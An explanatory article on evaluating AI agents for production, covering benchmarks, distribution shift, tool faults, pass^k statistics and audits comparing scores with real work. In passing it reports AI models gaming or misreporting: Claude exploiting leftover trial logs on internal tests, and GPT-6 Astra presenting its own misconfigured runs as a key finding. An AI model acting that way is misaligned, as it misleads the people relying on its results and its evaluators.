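# Testing AI Agents for Production: Tool Failures, Distribution Shift and Continual Learning

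## Static benchmarks, deployed agents and the ways conditions change

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search documents. Before releasing an agent, they usually run it on a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks with a grader. In production, real customers or business processes use the agent, and its actions have effects. These conditions differ from the benchmark, and the difference tends to grow over time as customers make different requests, tools break, suppliers rename parts of their interfaces, and the company hosting the model replaces it. A benchmark score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts success under these conditions.

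### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a desk lamp arrived cracked. The model alone can't act on this, because it only takes in and produces text. The software around it, the harness, sends the model the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model answers with a structured request to call the order-lookup tool. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input: one lamp, $40, delivered nine days ago, paid by credit card. On the next turn, the model requests the refund policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The model asks the customer to confirm, then requests a call to the refund tool. The harness runs that call, which issues the refund. The model then writes a closing message, and a stopping rule ends the run.

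Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they work in a loop, in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action. If an agent misreads a delivery date at the first step, that error can lead it to make a wrong payment at the last step.

Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. It also notes that some people use "harness" more broadly, for everything except the model. The broader meaning is convenient for testing because a test always runs the whole system. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses differ.

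### How a static benchmark scores the agent

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, tools and grading rules that testers run under the same conditions each time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one that closely resembles the refund example. Its retail half has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. A second language model, gpt-4-0613, plays the customer by following a hidden instruction. The researchers revised each instruction until only one final state of the shop's database could be correct. The agent's own instructions include the shop's policy. For example, a return requires a delivered order, and the refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

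When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its expected state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the refund amount. Each check is worth 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the agent must pass both. The program doesn't check the steps the agent took, so the conversation can vary freely. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can still pass after breaking the shop's policy, for example by filing the return without first getting the customer's explicit "yes".

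When test conditions are fixed, a team that rewrites an agent's instructions and sees the score rise knows that easier customer problems didn't cause the improvement. Two teams can also compare agents without sharing customers, and no customer loses money when a test goes wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists reproducibility as a strength of automated tests, but warns that they create false confidence when they don't match real usage.

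Keeping conditions fixed takes some care. On a few internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the log of code changes left by earlier trials. A fixed test can also repeat the same error on every run. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found, among other defects, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% after the test was repaired and run with a less restrictive harness, so most of the original shortfall came from the test and harness rather than the model.

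### What changes after release

A static benchmark holds constant at least six things that a shop cannot.

| What changes | In the refund example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | After a sale, most messages concern shoes in the wrong size | Covariate or label shift |
| The correct answer | The shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 | Concept shift |
| A tool's interface | The lookup tool's "order_id" field becomes "order_ref" | Interface drift |
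| A tool's availability | The payment service times out on a busy evening | Fault |
| The model or harness | The provider swaps the hosted model, or an engineer shortens the instructions | Drift in the agent |
| The agent's memory | A saved note, "refund cracked goods without a photo", outlives the rule behind it | Drift in the agent |

The first two rows are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the tasks and conditions an agent met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Statisticians define the main forms with two quantities, P(X) and P(Y | X), where X is the case as it reaches the agent and Y is the correct outcome, such as "refund" or "refuse". P(X) is how often each kind of case arrives, and P(Y | X) is the probability that each outcome is correct for a given case.

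- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The shop gets more shoes and fewer lamps, but any particular request deserves the answer it always did.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. A bad batch of lamps raises the share of cases that deserve a refund from 10% to 40%, while the deserving cases look just as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y | X) changes because the rule connecting cases to answers has changed. A lamp delivered three weeks ago used to earn a refund and now does not.

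Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak. This is label shift because the disease still produces the same symptoms, but P(Y | X) also changes because a cough is now stronger evidence of pneumonia. For that reason, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term "concept shift" only when both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) change. The shorter return window qualifies, since refundable cases no longer include three-week-old deliveries. Label shift and covariate shift can also occur together, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), when the input fully determines the label, as an order record and a clear policy often do.

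For agents, the type of shift depends on what counts as X. If X is the customer's message and the order, the new return window is concept shift. If X also includes the policy text that the agent looks up, the rule "do what the policy says" has not changed, and the agent has only received an unfamiliar input. An agent that reads and obeys the current policy can handle the revision, while one that relies on habit cannot, and a static benchmark may not distinguish the two. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agent's instructions, gpt-4o, the best model they tested, lost only 4.4 percentage points on the retail tasks but 22.4 on the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess. They took the retail result as a sign that most successes there came from common sense. That model dates from 2024, but the weakness lies in the tasks as much as in the model, because a good score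 is poor evidence that the agent will follow a new policy when common sense already gives the right answers.

Incoming traffic may not reveal the problem either. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap but the pictures stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the pictures alone. Likewise, customers may keep sending the same messages after the return window shrinks. Some assumption about what stays constant has to come from outside the data.

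Drift is distribution shift, or a change in the agent itself, that develops over calendar time. Many authors use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably, but the difference matters for testing because testers can create a shift in an afternoon, whereas they can observe drift only by measuring repeatedly. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies drift by the form of the transition. Drift is sudden if the 14-day window applies to every return from 1 March. It is gradual if orders placed before 1 March keep the old window, so that both rules apply for some weeks and the new one takes over case by case. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift from incremental drift, in which a single process changes in small steps, as when the shop replaces a few products each week. Recurrent drift brings back an earlier state, as when customers return unwanted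 presents every January. A test set collected in October contains none of these returns.

### Faults, loud and silent

Shift concerns the whole population of cases, whereas a fault is an event in a tool call: a response that is missing, late, wrong or an error. One failed payment on a Tuesday leaves the distribution of requests where it was. (A failure rate that climbs over a year would be drift.)

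The vocabulary comes from the engineering discipline of dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the discipline's terms and gives fault, error and failure separate meanings. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), applies them to agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When a tool server returns something other than what the caller expects, the server has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the agent.

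Researchers differ on whether to group changes in a tool's format with tool failures. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) lists "schema drift", a change in the format of a tool's data, as a fault alongside timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses and stale records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately measures tool failures, harmless-looking changes to the environment such as renamed parameters or reordered fields, and rewordings of the user's request. The second division is better here because retrying may fix a timeout but will never fix a renamed field. A renamed field is an example of "interface drift", in which a tool or website changes how it is described, named or laid out but keeps the same purpose.

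A loud fault announces itself, for example by a timeout or an error code. A silent fault looks like a normal result. Suppose the order lookup returns an error. The agent at least has the information it needs to try again or call a human. Now suppose the lookup returns yesterday's copy of the record, which lacks the refund that a colleague issued this morning. Every field is well formed, and the agent pays the customer twice. (Papers often write "explicit" and "implicit" for loud and silent. The "silent drop" in Iannillo and colleagues' list is something else, a call that never returns, and it becomes loud as soon as the harness enforces a time limit.)

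Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as one lost connection, clears on its own, so a retry works. An intermittent fault, such as a payment service that becomes unreliable at peak hours, comes and goes in bursts, so an immediate retry may fail during the same burst. A permanent fault, such as an expired password for the refund tool, recurs on every call until someone repairs it, so the agent should stop and hand the case over.

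Iannillo and colleagues studied how often these faults appear in public bug reports and code-change discussions from 1,774 MCP projects. Of the 13,824 failure reports they could classify by type and persistence, 91.3% described permanent faults and 0.75% transient ones. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, and wrong or malformed content 19.1%. These are shares of reported failures, and the shares in service could be very different, because people rarely report a connection that dropped once and can't report a silent fault until they notice it.

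Fault injection means deliberately causing faults at chosen points to observe how a system responds. Engineers did this to hardware and ordinary software long before language models existed. Netflix made a bolder version famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down machines running the company's live service, so that its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. Netflix's engineers described the wider practice in *Chaos Engineering* (2017). *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) distinguishes it from older fault injection because the experiment takes place in production, with a stated hypothesis and precautions to limit the damage. Agent researchers use the name more often than they follow the practice. Gupta presents *ReliabilityBench* as chaos engineering, but it injects faults into simulated shops and calendars,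 which makes it the older kind of fault injection.

### Counting successes over repeated attempts

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, even when nothing outside the agent changes, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Three measures deal with this.

- **pass@1** is the average probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
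- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

To estimate them, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing E for the average over tasks, and (n choose k) for the number of ways to pick k trials out of n, the estimates are:

pass@1 = E[ c / n ]

pass@k = 1 − E[ (n − c choose k) / (n choose k) ]

pass^k = E[ (c choose k) / (n choose k) ]

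The last formula gives the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. For example, with three successes in four trials and k = 2, pass^2 is 3/6, while pass@2 is 1.

Programmers had used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code generation, where unit tests can pick out a correct answer. An agent handling refunds gets one attempt per customer, and the shop needs every attempt to succeed. For that situation, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which measures the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. On the retail tasks, their gpt-4o agent had a pass@1 of about 61% but a pass^8 below 25%.

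The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), kept the pass^k measure and added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also act on the shared environment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@1 in telecom was 49%, about the same as its airline score, but its pass^k fell faster as k grew. An agent can therefore have the same average success in two domains but be less consistent in one of them. These models have long been superseded, and their scores are now useful only as illustrations. All k attempts use the same request, the same database and working tools, and only the wording of the conversation varies, so a high pass^k does not show whether an agent can handle distribution shift or tool faults.

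### Agents that learn

Changes to the agent's memory, the last row of the table, can improve its performance. In continual learning, an agent improves from experience over a sequence of tasks while keeping what it learned earlier. The characteristic failure is forgetting, in which performance on earlier tasks falls after the agent learns from later ones. Measuring continual learning or forgetting requires an ordered sequence of tasks and metrics specific to each.

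An agent can learn in two ways. Further training can change the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour. Alternatively, the harness can store new information while the weights stay the same. This might be a note about a past case, a record it can retrieve in a later session, or what Hugging Face calls a skill, a reusable package of knowledge that the agent loads when it needs to do a particular multi-step job. The refund agent might save the note "for cracked goods, check the delivery date before asking for a photo" and see it again when the next customer reports a broken lamp.

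Most current agent studies test the second way. It is cheap, and it works with a hosted model whose weights the shop cannot change. Staff can also read and delete a note, which nobody can do with a single lesson stored in the weights. But stored notes can become outdated. A note that records the 30-day window was correct when the agent wrote it, but after the policy revision the agent will answer wrongly until someone, or the agent itself, corrects the note.

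## Statistical theory: what a fixed test set can and cannot predict

### A score belongs to its mix of tasks

Success in production is a weighted average. Suppose a shop sorts its customers' requests into types. If w_t is the share of requests that belong to type t, and p_t is the agent's probability of success on that type, then

production success = Σ w_t p_t

where the sum runs over all the types. A benchmark score has the same form, except that the weights come from whichever tasks the benchmark's builders happened to write.

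Say an agent succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 55% of hard ones, such as orders split between two payment methods. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%. If 80% of a shop's real requests are hard, the same agent succeeds on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63% of all requests.

The tester can easily correct this gap by reporting success separately for each task type, then averaging the results using each type's share of tasks in the production logs. The reweighted average is less precise. With 50 test tasks of each type and one run per task, the standard error rises from 3.8 percentage points at the even mix to 5.7 at the 20/80 mix, because the 50 hard tasks now get most of the weight.

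Reweighting works only if each p_t is the same in production as in the test, and if every type of request appears in the test. Concept shift breaks the first condition. If new return rules cut the agent's success on hard refunds from 55% to 35%, production success drops to 47%, but reweighting the old results still gives 63% because the old tasks and their answer key don't reflect the new rules. Defining a type too broadly can also break the first condition, and this is harder to notice, because the "hard" refunds in production may be harder than those in the test.

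When a type is missing from the test, there is no p_t to reweight. Suppose one request in ten is a gift return, and the benchmark has no such tasks. If the agent succeeds on 63% of the other requests, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56.7% to 66.7%. No analysis of the existing results can narrow that range. The shop has to write gift-return tasks or assume something about how well the agent handles them.

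A shop that sees its success rate fall will want to know which of these problems it has. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to find out, provided that someone has labelled some of the new cases. Their running example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They construct a "shared" population from the kinds of people common in both states, then get from one state to the other in three steps whose effects add up to the whole drop:

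- **West Virginia's people to the shared people, with West Virginia's outcomes.** A large drop here means that Maryland has more of the cases that were already hard. Reweighting the training data can help.
- **West Virginia's outcomes to Maryland's, for the same shared people.** This step isolates concept shift. The remedy is new labels, or an extra input that explains why similar people fare differently in the two states.
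- **The shared people to Maryland's people, with Maryland's outcomes.** A drop here comes from cases that were rare or absent in West Virginia, so someone has to collect more of them.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between familiar and rare cases is partly arbitrary. Applying the method to agents takes further work, because an agent's case includes tool results that depend on the agent's earlier actions.

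Concept shift may be common. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to census and traffic data from different places and years in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of settings where accuracy dropped by more than eight points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop. They suspect that missing variables are the cause, and expect less concept shift in image and text tasks, where the input usually contains most of what determines the answer. A refund agent probably falls somewhere in between, because it reads text, but the right answer may depend on information missing from that text, such as a promise that a colleague made by phone.

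### The same average, very different consistency

Averaging over tasks also hides how the successes are spread. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore look like this:

| | Every task succeeds 60% of the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 20% of the time |
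|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.9% | 91.6% |

Once the shop knows which half of the tasks the agent in the right-hand column fails, it can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. The other agent has a higher pass@8, but the shop can't safely leave any kind of request to it.

Pass^2 exactly equals the square of pass@1 plus the variance of p across tasks, which gives 36% for the first agent and 52% for the second. More generally, for a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. Gupta notes that pass^k equals pass@1 to the power k when runs are independent. This is true of a single task, but for a whole benchmark it underestimates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 averaged 73.79% and had a pass^3 of 58.82%. With the same average on equally hard tasks,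 its pass^3 would have been about 40%.

### Rare failures

Suppose the agent has handled 300 test refunds without paying a wrong amount. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A shop that issues 10,000 refunds a month could still be paying the wrong amount on nearly 100 of them.

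Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the general rule, an upper limit of roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% between two months, a tester needs roughly 2,300 runs in each month.

### When runs are not independent

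Those 300 runs might consist of 30 tasks with ten runs each. In the extreme case, where each task either always works or always fails, the nine repeats add nothing. The tester has 30 observations, and a clean record is compatible with failure on up to 9.5% of tasks. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an approximation:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m the number per task, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much information as about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is a little over 5%. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) derives significance tests for agent consistency and states their two assumptions, that outputs are independent given the prompts and that all tasks have the same expected consistency. The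 agent in the right-hand column above would violate the second assumption.

Tasks are only one thing that runs can have in common. Three thousand runs on one afternoon share a model version, a payment provider and a network, so they reveal very little about an outage that happens once a month. They also share a harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much that matters, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They split the variation in scores into parts due to models, tasks, harnesses and the combinations of these. In simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of models is

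reliability = M / (M + T/n_tasks + H/n_harnesses + e/(n_tasks × n_harnesses))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, H is the equivalent for harnesses, and e is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and e but doesn't change H/n_harnesses. Hardy and colleagues took nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of their two sources, and each used only two or three harnesses. They calculated that with so few harnesses, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

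The relevant reliability figure depends on what a team is choosing. For a team buying a finished product, it is the reliability of ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, which was 0.935 to 0.994. Reliability was much lower, 0.148 to 0.841, for ranking the models themselves, which is the ranking a team relies on when it keeps its own harness and picks a new model from a leaderboard. These figures describe generalization to more tasks like the benchmark's own, and production requests may be quite different.

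### How faults accumulate over a run

Even a low fault rate per tool call can affect a large share of runs. If each call independently has probability q of encountering a fault, a run of n calls has probability 1 − (1 − q)^n of encountering at least one. With q = 2% and n = 20, about 33% of runs encounter a fault.

Short benchmark tasks therefore understate the problem. In Gupta's simulated domains, tasks averaged from 2.1 calls (scheduling) to 5.4 (travel). At a fault rate of 2% per call, only about 4% to 10% of such runs would encounter a fault. A tester can compensate by injecting faults more often. At 20% per call, about 70% of 5.4-call runs encounter one, the same share as for 60-call runs at 2%. But the two tests still aren't equivalent, because an agent 50 calls into a job has more to keep track of than one on its fourth call.

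An agent can also recover from a fault. If it recovers from four faults in five, a 2% fault rate per call leaves a 0.4% chance of an unrecovered fault, and 7.7% of 20-call runs fail instead of 33%. The number of failed runs also depends on how faults cluster, not just on their average rate. Suppose the average is still 2% per call, but only because the payment service is completely down 2% of the time. Then only about 2% of short runs meet a fault, but those runs meet it on every call, and retrying won't help.

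### Accuracy on the line

None of this arithmetic connects success on tested cases with success on untested ones. In image classification, researchers found a pattern that seemed to connect them. Earlier theory only bounded the gap between a model's accuracies on two distributions by a measure of the distance between them, so almost any gap was possible when that distance was large. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. When they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line.

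The line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variance (R² = 0.997) among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of it. For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Models generally lost accuracy under the shift, so a model's ordinary score was a poor estimate of its shifted score, but models that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted one. A team could test a few models under both conditions, fit the line, and use it to estimate other models' shifted accuracy from their ordinary scores.

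Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases on the same data where models with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. This can happen when a model learns a shortcut. If the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model that relies on grass to identify them scores well on similar photographs but misses a cow on a beach. The team argues that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of how those studies sampled models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for one fixed length of time, the pattern disappeared from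 their plot. They also found some degree of inverse correlation in four of five other datasets.

An overall trend can also hide an opposite one in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined chest X-rays from a new hospital system. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. They had searched for such a subset, so the result is partly cherry-picked, but they checked it on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive trend. The problem was much smaller in a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, where the largest comparable subset was only 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes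 the problem to the shifted test sets, which omit the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful.

How well the line fits also depends on the type of shift. Liu and colleagues compared 22 learning algorithms, each in 200 configurations. When they simulated a change in the age mix, with no concept shift, R² was 0.841. In the five settings where concept shift caused at least 60% of the drop, R² ranged from 0.038 to 0.511. So the line is most trustworthy when the mix of requests changes, and in that case reweighting may already be enough.

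### Carrying the idea over to agents

The 2021 experiments don't apply directly to agents, because each classifier was trained on data like its ordinary test set, whereas an agent benchmark is rarely a sample of the language model's training data. Agents can still acquire something like a shortcut. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that developers adjust prompts, time limits and recovery rules after watching their agents fail on a benchmark, and some of those adjustments may help only on that benchmark. The relevant studies all compare one test with another, because none has outcomes from production.

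A fixed test set can predict agents' rankings well when little changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used subsets of tasks from eight benchmarks to predict agents' full scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 with the best selection methods. Predictions of the scores themselves were less stable, with R² falling from 0.90 to 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar harness. This resembles accuracy on the line, where the order is also more stable than the scores. However, the test was fairly easy because the tasks used for prediction came from the benchmark being predicted.

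Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agents on new tasks, drawn from research papers mostly in fields that CORE-Bench had not covered. The agents were built on OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They scored 84.6% to 97.4% on the corrected benchmark and 84.2% to 100% on the new tasks. That is encouraging, but there were only 19 new tasks, and the 95% interval around 84.2% runs from 62.4% to 94.5%. The researchers had also removed five tasks after finding errors in them while reviewing the agents' wrong answers, which was more likely to raise scores than to lower them. Every agent scored near the ceiling, so the results can't show whether rankings carry over to new tasks.

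*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) reports a less favourable result from a competition for industrial maintenance agents. Every entry used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, and competed first on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 over 20 teams in the planning track, where the mean score fell by 11.3 points, and −0.13 over 13 teams in the execution track. One scenario was worth nine points, so luck could easily reorder the teams. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, a difference of three scenarios. The organizers also carried forward each team's best public entry, which tends to inflate the public score.

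Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, put a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 around that execution result and treat it as only suggestive. They propose ranking agents by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on other cases, such as other equipment or reworded requests. They would drop their concern about leaderboards if these correlations usually exceeded 0.85, but they acknowledge that there is too little evidence to tell.

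How well a test predicts performance on a job seems to depend heavily on how closely it resembles that job. *AutoXRD* (2026) compared ten models on answering questions about X-ray diffraction, a method for identifying crystalline materials, and on carrying out whole analyses with tools. The rank correlation between the two was 0.648, and 10 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding for agents, had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with those on three general question-answering tests. But its spatial-planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks, across 12 models.

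## Audits: benchmark scores compared with real work

To measure a benchmark's predictive validity directly, researchers must compare several agents' scores before release with their success rates in service. Most audits don't include this comparison. In some, researchers check the benchmark's own answers. In others, a judge assesses the agents' work by the standards of a real customer or employer.

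### Errors in the answer key

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the faults included wrong labels and ambiguous specifications. A wrong label can cause an agent to fail a task even if it changed the booking correctly. If this happened on all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score 52%. The real maximum is less clear, because an agent may sometimes guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous task, and a wrong label can also count a mistake as correct.

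Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with those on the 26 clean tasks, and accuracy was higher on the clean tasks in every case. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, was also noticeably better. They had expected this because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because a wrong key tends to produce the same wrong mark on every run. The faulty tasks may also have been the more complicated ones, which would make the clean set easier. The clean scores are also less precise, since the standard error at 70% success is about 9 points with 26 tasks, compared with 6.5 with 50.

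Auditors have paid even more attention to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a problem report, and writes a patch. One group of automated tests then checks that the patch fixes the problem, and another checks that everything else still works. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. That error rate hardly affects a comparison between models that score 30% and 60%, but it can obscure a two-point difference between models near the top.

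OpenAI found similar defects in another coding benchmark and traced them to the way open-source projects work. Contributors write tests to check one specific change, so those tests can reject a different but correct solution. The problem description may also leave out decisions people made in a long discussion. Such defects also occur outside coding benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* announced in October 2026 that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

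### Contamination and the harness

Contamination means a model saw the test tasks or their solutions during training. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its projects, including the accepted fixes, are public. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and poor test design now limited the benchmark's use for measuring the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Raj and colleagues cite success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench and 36% on a continuously refreshed version, but some of that difference may come from harder tasks.

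Private code avoids the problem of published solutions. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from production codebases licensed from other businesses, covering work such as billing and tax calculation. It tested eight combinations of model and harness over 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness had the highest score, 38.8% (31 of 80 runs). Because those runs repeat only ten tasks, they might be worth about 18 independent runs, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task. The 95% interval would then be about 20% to 60%. The absence of contamination can't alone explain the low score, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much company-specific knowledge they require. The agents' patches also did not go into production.

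The harness can matter as much as the tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports an extreme case. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark operator's standard harness and 99.9% with an alternative called a Provider Adapter. The standard harness ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, so low effort doesn't explain the lower score. A company that plans to use its own harness can't tell from either score how well the model will perform with it.

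### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an audit in which project maintainers, instead of automated tests, judged AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems without knowing which were written by AI. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated tests.

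The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted months or years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average benchmark score of about 58%, a raw acceptance rate of about 23% and an adjusted rate of about 33%.

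That adjustment is the least certain part of the estimate. With only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Still, the gap is large across this range, and it appeared in all three projects.

Many of the maintainers' complaints concerned code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. But some patches that passed the tests broke other code or did not fix the problem. A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean that maintainers accepted more patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude 4 Opus had 60, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of the newer model's work. Most of the improvement came from problems where the older model's patch failed and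 the newer model's patch worked but was badly written.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Part of the gap therefore reflects stricter grading. How much that matters depends on whether a team reviews every patch, and so can ask the agent for another draft, or lets the agent change its product unsupervised and gets the first draft.

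These decisions were hypothetical and concerned old problems in private copies of the code. They are a better proxy for production outcomes than automated tests are, but they don't measure those outcomes directly. An earlier METR experiment came closer to measuring them. In early 2025, open-source developers in the experiment worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. But the experiment measured people working with AI tools, and a single result can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped them more.

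### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

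Despite the 65% score, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra could meet many criteria for a research report and still get the main conclusion wrong. In one pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

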